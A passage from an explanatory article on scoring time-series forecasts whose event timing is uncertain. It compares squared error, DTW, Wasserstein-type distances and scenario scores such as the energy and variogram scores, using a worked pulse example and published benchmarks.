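| One beat missing | 0.0020 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Shifted by half a beat | 0.0321 | 1.00 | 0 |

MSE ranks the shifted signal last, with 16 times the error of the signal that lacks a beat. A flat line at the mean would have less than half the error of the shifted signal, as with the misplaced pulses. Its MSE would equal the signal's variance, which is 0.0144, since shrinking every beat to a quarter of its height gives an error of 0.0081, or 9/16 of the variance.

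Neither version of the loop score treats a short delay as a small mistake. Without the timing factor, the shifted signal scores almost perfectly. With it, the signal scores 0, the same as one smoothed until no beats remain. The test included only one shift, of half a beat, so it does not show how the score changes as the delay grows. The test did not include DTW.

On electricity-transformer data at a horizon of 48 steps, Transformer, FEDformer and Autoformer all had an MSE of 0.12 but scored 0.01, 0.21 and 0.42 on loops and timing. This is the study's best evidence that forecasts with the same squared error can look very different.

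#### The BITS benchmark

The top-ranked models differed between MSE and DTW in a larger benchmark, published by Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *BITS*. It covers eleven datasets of unevenly spaced observations, from hospital readings to seabird tracking. All the trainable models were trained to minimise squared error. TiWeaver and ASTGI had the best average rank on MSE, and TFMixer had the best on DTW.

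The paper also plots two forecasts of US climate data. In one, Warpformer has the lower MSE, but NeuralFlows has the lower DTW and follows the rises and falls more closely. In the other, APN has the lower MSE, while mTAN has the lower DTW and captures several of the sharp changes. Cases like these motivate phase-tolerant measures, but the paper chose these two plots to illustrate the point.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the DTW formula in BITS adds up absolute differences, whereas MSE squares them. This would make the two rank some models differently even without warping. The benchmark's rankings by mean absolute error (MAE), which involves no warping, differ from those by MSE. On the hospital data, TFMixer is fifth of the sixteen specialised models on MSE and first on MAE. On the climate data, averaged over all forecasts, NeuralFlows has a lower MAE than Warpformer (0.372 against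 0.380) but a higher MSE. To isolate the effect of alignment, one would have to compare DTW with MAE, or use squared differences in both scores.

The DTW formula also pairs observations by their position in the list, not by their time. In unevenly spaced data, a shift of one position can be a short or long delay, so forecasts with very different timing errors may get the same DTW score.

#### How much the choice has mattered

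The best model can differ even between pointwise measures. *QuitoBench* (2026) ranked forecasting models by both MSE and MAE in 232,200 test cases. The same model came first on both in only 54.4% of cases, although CrossFormer led the overall ranking on each measure. *Beyond MSE* (2026) scored unevenly sampled series over continuous time instead of only at the observed points. This reversed the order of at least one pair of models on five of eight datasets and changed the best model on two. Neither comparison involves tolerance of timing errors, so a new winner under DTW is only weak evidence that timing is the reason.

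The direct tests are small. The June 2026 study compared five models, which gives ten pairs per dataset, and DTW reversed the order of none of them. BITS compares far more models, but its difference in overall winners could come from alignment, from the switch from squared to absolute error, or from both. There is little other evidence, partly because researchers usually rank models by average pointwise error, a habit that Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto criticise.

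The sorted-value distance has changed rankings more, at least on the chaotic Lorenz-63 system, where it reversed the order of DLinear and Koopa by a wide margin. The largest effects, however, come from comparing a forecast that contains events with one that doesn't. Tolerating short shifts changed the winner in almost half of the homes that Haben and colleagues studied, and wider windows reversed Owens's solar wind comparison. Models trained on squared error smooth away some of the peaks whose timing they can't predict, so a phase-tolerant measure makes less difference when comparing these models with each other.

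## Forecasts when the timing is uncertain

Suppose the evening peak is certain to come as a pulse of height 4, but is equally likely to arrive at step 3, 4 or 5 of the eight. The forecaster must commit before seeing the outcome, so the best forecast has the lowest expected score, the average of its scores against the three possible outcomes. The averaged forecast in the table is the mean of these outcomes at each step, which gives 4/3 at steps 3, 4 and 5.

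| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | DTW | Sorted values | Banded DTW, w = 1 | Time axis, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 10.67 | 5.33 | 10.67 | 10.67 | 10.67 | 0.89 |
| All zeros | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | undefined |
| Full pulse at step 4 | 21.33 | 5.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Full pulse at step 7 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 3 |

The averaged forecast has the lowest possible expected squared error, 10.67, all of which comes from the uncertain timing. Any other forecast's expected score is higher by its squared distance from the average, which is another 10.67 for the pulse at step 4.

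A full pulse forecast at an hour where the event has probability p has an expected squared error of 32(1 − p), which is lower than the all-zero forecast's error of 16 only if p is above one half. If the event is equally likely at any of n hours, the averaged forecast has an expected squared error of 16(1 − 1/n), which approaches the all-zero forecast's error as n grows.

Under absolute error, the best forecast has no peak, even though a peak is certain to occur. The chance of the peak at any given hour is at most one third, so the median is zero at every hour.

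DTW and the sorted-value distance favour the sharp pulse, but they also give a perfect score to a pulse at step 7, when the event cannot happen. The time-axis distance ranks the pulse at step 4 best and the one at step 7 worst.

### The best forecast under each measure

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the theory behind these differences. A score is consistent for a feature of the forecaster's probability distribution, such as its mean, if reporting that feature always minimises the expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean, which for a whole trajectory is the hour-by-hour mean, and absolute error is consistent for the median.

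A simulation in the same paper shows how misleading a mismatch can be. Three people forecast a volatile asset price for 100,000 days. A statistician who knows the process reports the true mean each day, an optimist always reports 5, and a pessimist always reports 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist is slightly ahead of the statistician, with 0.96 against 0.97. This is because the statistician reports the mean, while the median minimizes expected absolute error and is less than half the mean here. Reporting the median instead lowers the statistician's absolute error to 0.86.

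Under DTW, the best forecast is a different kind of average. *Revisiting Inaccuracies of Time Series Averaging under Dynamic Time Warping* (2018) defines the mean of a set of series as any series with the smallest sum of squared DTW distances to them. If the distance is a square root, as in Jain's definition, a mean also has the lowest expected DTW score on the scale used here. A mean always exists but need not be unique, and computing one is NP-hard. *Exact Mean Computation in Dynamic Time Warping Spaces* (Brill, Fluschnik and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact method for the general case and a fast exact method for series with only two values, like these pulses.

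All 21 forecasts with a single block of 4s away from the edges score zero under DTW, though only three of them are possible outcomes. *An Average-Compress Algorithm for the Sample Mean Problem under Dynamic Time Warping* (2019) argues that the ordinary mean can be a poor average of series that differ in timing. In this example, the ordinary mean is a low hump, while a DTW mean keeps the peak's full height but does not determine its hour.

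Under the sorted-value distance, the best forecast's largest value is the mean of the possible outcomes' largest values, its second-largest value is the mean of their second-largest values, and so on. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) states the general result. All three outcomes contain one 4 and seven 0s, so the best forecast does too, in any order. Uncertainty about the peak's timing therefore doesn't blur the forecast, but uncertainty about its length does. If the peak were equally likely to last one hour or two, the best forecast would have one value of 4 and one of 2, which matches neither outcome.

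DTW has a similar limit when the event may not happen. If a pulse of height 4 occurs with probability q, the best forecast under DTW is a pulse of height 4q, which is half the full height when q is one half.

Under the Wasserstein distance along the time axis, the best forecast has a running total at each step equal to the median of the possible running totals. The event has arrived by step 3 in one case out of three and by step 4 in two out of three, so the median jumps from 0 to 1 at step 4. The forecast is not blurred because it is a single pulse at the median arrival time.

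Limited tolerance changes which forecast is best. Gneiting notes that if a forecast counts as right within a distance c of the outcome and wrong otherwise, the best choice is the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability. Banded DTW treats a pulse this way, so with w = 1 the pulse at step 4 scores zero and every other forecast scores more. But if the event could come at any of steps 2 to 7, no forecast pulse would have more than half the possibilities within one step of it. A full pulse would then score 16 at best, the same as the row of zeros, and a half-height pulse would do better, with 12. The measure therefore favours a blurred forecast again once the uncertainty is wider than the tolerance.

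### Is squared error wrong?

In the statisticians' view, squared error correctly scores the sharp pulse as an answer to a different question, namely how much demand to expect at each hour. Gneiting blames people who request "some" forecast and then apply "some" score to it. Forecasters need to know in advance either which score will be used or which feature to report. Few of the many papers that make this choice discuss it. In 2008, 58 of the 63 forecasting papers that Gneiting counted in the journal *Monthly Weather Review* used squared error.

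This is also an objection to reporting MSE and DTW side by side for the same forecast, as Viswanath and colleagues do. When the timing is uncertain, no single forecast can be best on both. Gneiting supports using several scores only if all of them are consistent for the same feature. Someone who reports DTW only as a diagnostic, not to choose between forecasts, can reasonably ignore that restriction.

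People who need the shape of the event object that the mean trajectory never happens, because demand will not be 4/3 for three hours in a row on any evening. The averaged forecast gives the right total, 4 units, but someone checking a cable would read a peak of 1.33 from it when the real peak will certainly be 4. Le Guen and Thome make this point with three forecasts of a sudden drop that have equal MSE. One misses the drop, another predicts it slightly late, and the third predicts it on time but at the wrong size. They consider the last two more useful for regulating a system because both anticipate the drop.

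Each side is right about its own users, and they disagree mostly about which feature to forecast. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) leaves that choice to the decision maker, who knows the consequences of an inaccurate forecast.

Combining scores is a common compromise. *PROSWIN* (2026), a model that forecasts solar wind speed from images of the Sun, is judged on a weighted mean of its hourly error and its error at the peaks of fast streams. The hourly error has double weight because it rests on 123,129 predictions and the peak error on only 284 peaks. With equal weights, a model could improve its score by adding spurious spikes. The weighting is sensible, but it is hard to say what feature of the future the forecast with the best combined score would represent.

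The risk of spurious spikes is larger for scores that count only hits. *Can Time-Series Foundation Models Perform Building Energy Management Tasks?* (2025) uses one such score, the share of real peaks that have a forecast peak close enough in time and size. In the uncertain-arrival example, with a tolerance of one step, a forecast with spikes at steps 3 and 5 would score a hit every time, although one of the two spikes is always false. The paper also reports root mean squared error and DTW, which both penalise the extra spike.

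### Issuing many scenarios

A forecaster can avoid the choice by issuing a set of possible trajectories, called scenarios. Here, the set that matches the forecaster's beliefs is the three pulses, each with probability one third. Each user can derive a forecast from this set. The supplier takes the mean across scenarios for each hour, and the cable planner takes the highest value in each scenario.

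Scoring a set of scenarios requires a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster issues the true distribution. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, review the main candidates. The energy score is

$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - y\rVert - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - X'\rVert,$$

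where X and X′ are independent random draws from the scenarios, y is the outcome, and the bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences. The left-hand term is the average distance from the scenarios to the outcome, and the other term gives credit for spread. *Fast and interpretable electricity consumption scenario generation for individual consumers* (2024) chose this score for household demand because the best forecast under MSE understates how much a household's use varies.

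The variogram score compares differences between hours:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left(\mathbb{E}\,|X_i - X_j|^p - |y_i - y_j|^p\right)^2.$$

The user chooses the weights w and the power p, and p is often 0.5. The table gives expected scores for the uncertain arrival, with p = 0.5, equal weights and each pair of hours counted once.

| Forecast | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
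| The three possible pulses | 1.89 | 16 |
| Same chances, each hour drawn separately | 2.12 | 16.6 |
| Same chances, all three hours together | 3.01 | 21.3 |
| Three pulses, all one step late | 2.51 | 21.3 |
| Three pulses, all three steps late | 3.77 | 32 |
| Averaged forecast alone | 3.27 | 24.9 |
| Full pulse at step 4 alone | 3.77 | 32 |
| All zeros | 4 | 28 |

The honest set does best on both scores. The next two rows show why a separate forecast for each hour is not enough. In all three top rows, steps 3, 4 and 5 each have a one-third chance of the value 4, so a score that checks one hour at a time cannot distinguish these rows. But drawing the hours separately gives no peak in 8 cases out of 27, and drawing them together gives a three-hour peak one time in three and no peak otherwise.

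Both scores still only partly tolerate timing errors. They worsen as the whole set of scenarios slips by one, two and three steps, then stop changing because no scenario overlaps the outcome any more. Under the variogram score, the set that is three steps late scores worse than a forecast of no event, so the double penalty still occurs.

#### How well the scores detect wrong timing patterns

Pic and colleagues cite studies in which the energy score was more sensitive to errors in the mean than to errors in how values depend on each other, and discriminated less well as the number of values grew. In one test in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), the true correlation between two values was −0.8 and the forecast assumed 0.3. The energy score changed by 5%, compared with about 25% for the variogram score.

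The pulse example shows the opposite. Drawing the hours separately raises the energy score by 12% but the variogram score by only 4%. The variogram score rises less because most pairs in its sum include an hour that is always zero, and those pairs contribute the same amount in all three of the top rows. Counting only the pairs among steps 3 to 5 changes the variogram scores to 2.7, 3.3 and 8.0, a rise of 22% for the separate draws. The score therefore depends heavily on how the pairs are weighted. *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts* (2015) weights each pair by the inverse square of the time between its hours, to focus on rapid changes in wind speed.

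The variogram score's power p also matters. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) uses an index of how clearly each score separates the true model from wrong ones. The energy score averaged 1.23 on this index, and the variogram score averaged 2.79 with p = 0.5, 5.30 with p = 1 and 78.13 with p = 2. Although p = 2 had the highest average, it was the only setting that sometimes ranked wrong models ahead of the true one.

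The variogram score also cannot detect a constant bias, because adding the same amount to every hour of every scenario leaves it unchanged. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both scores. If fitting a model with each score gives different parameters, the model probably has the wrong pattern of errors over time.

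The variogram score can take too long to compute. *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (2024) calls it intractable for 300 solar sites, 48 hours and 200 scenarios, a case that requires about 41 billion basic steps per forecast. A single series with the same number of hours and scenarios requires fewer than half a million.

#### Scoring the arrival time

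Neither score measures a delay in hours, but *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds one that does. Its benchmark finds each scenario's first-passage time, the first step at which the series crosses a threshold. It then compares the distribution of these times with the real crossing time using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the energy score for a single number.

In the example, with a threshold of 2, the honest set scores 0.44 steps, the set one step late 0.78 and the set three steps late 2.56. This score keeps growing after the pulses stop overlapping. For a single forecast pulse it equals the absolute timing error, so the pulse at step 4 scores 0.67, as it did on the time axis. A scenario that never crosses the threshold has no arrival time, so the score depends on how such cases are handled.

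The benchmark covers 94 forecasting tasks and also includes the energy and variogram scores. Many leading models predict only quantiles for each hour, so Yao and colleagues first had to turn those into trajectories, for example by estimating from past data how strongly each step correlates with the previous one. TimesFM-3, which had the best hour-by-hour scores, reached 0.5446 on the combined trajectory score after this conversion. PathFM, which generates whole trajectories directly, reached 0.5458, a difference that was not statistically significant. Good hourly forecasts plus a simple rule for linking the hours can thus score about as well as a model that generates trajectories directly. But the rule did worse than PathFM's own links between hours when Yao and colleagues applied both to the same hourly values.

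Le Guen and Thome also developed STRIPE++, which trains a model to produce a small set of sharp trajectories, such as ten, instead of a single forecast. The trajectories differ in shape and timing.

### When early and late mistakes cost different amounts

For the basin operator, a late forecast is worse than an early one. If each hour late is k times as bad as each hour early, the score is the asymmetric absolute error. Gneiting gives the best forecast under it as a quantile. The operator should prepare for the time by which the flood has a 1/(1 + k) probability of arriving.

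In the uncertain-arrival example, the operator should prepare for step 4 if k is below 2 and for step 3 if it is above 2; at k = 2 the two are equally good. With 100 scenarios and k = 9, the operator would prepare for the hour by which the flood has arrived in 10 of them. Doubling the late part of the time-axis distance has the same effect as setting k = 2, and DILATE's penalty matrix allows a similar preference during training. But a forecast that is already shifted early suits only users with the same k, whereas scenarios let each user apply their own.

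Suppose the owner's battery holds 4 units, enough to cancel the whole peak, and has to follow a schedule fixed the day before. If the owner empties it at step 4, the peak disappears on one day in three and stays at 4 on the others, for an average of 2.67. If the owner spreads the discharge evenly over steps 3 to 5, the peak is 2.67 every day. The averages are equal, but under a tariff that charges for the highest peak of the month, spreading is much better, because the other schedule almost certainly leaves at least one peak of 4. The averaged forecast therefore gives the better schedule under this tariff, even though it looks useless as a picture of the evening.

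A battery that can respond to the meter can wait until demand rises, so its owner mainly needs to know that a peak is coming and how late it could be. An early forecast costs this owner more than a late one. If each hour early costs k times as much as each hour late, the best forecast is the time by which the peak will have arrived with probability k/(1 + k).

### Trading accuracy for an earlier signal

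Some users would accept a less accurate forecast if it turned earlier. Wildi (2026), in *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier*, notes that MSE-optimal forecasts of slowly changing series tend to lag. In an artificial example, each value is a weighted sum of the latest ten random shocks, with weights that fall by 10% per step. The best five-step-ahead forecast under squared error has a correlation of 0.51 with the value it predicts but 0.86 with the current value. Plotted over time, it moves with the series instead of ahead of it. Laperre and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this in their solar storm forecasts.

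Wildi's remedy is to fix the forecast's correlation with the current value at a lower level and then maximise its correlation with the target. In this example the solution is a multiple of the MSE forecast minus a multiple of the current value.

| | MSE forecast | Partly decoupled | Fully decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the current value | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Correlation with the value five steps ahead | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
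| Lead over the MSE forecast, in steps | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The forecasts can explain 26%, 18% and 7% of the target's variance, which are the squares of their correlations with it. A lead of two steps loses about a third of what the MSE forecast explains, and a lead of four steps loses about three quarters. Wildi proves that no linear forecast with the same correlation to the target can have a larger lead, and that the lead has an upper limit if the correlation must stay positive. The MSE forecast is one point on this frontier between correlation and lead.

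A longer horizon does not produce the lead. In another artificial series, extending the MSE forecast from three steps to 20 reduced the delay for slow movements only from 4.01 to 3.96 steps.

The theory covers linear forecasts of single series whose statistical behaviour is stable. The lead is an average over all their rises and falls, so the lead at the next event may differ. In one of Wildi's examples, full decoupling reversed the direction of a linear trend. An application to US GDP moved the indicator's strongest correlation four quarters ahead, but the data, from 1992 to 2024, contain only three recessions, too few to show how much warning the indicator would give of the next one.
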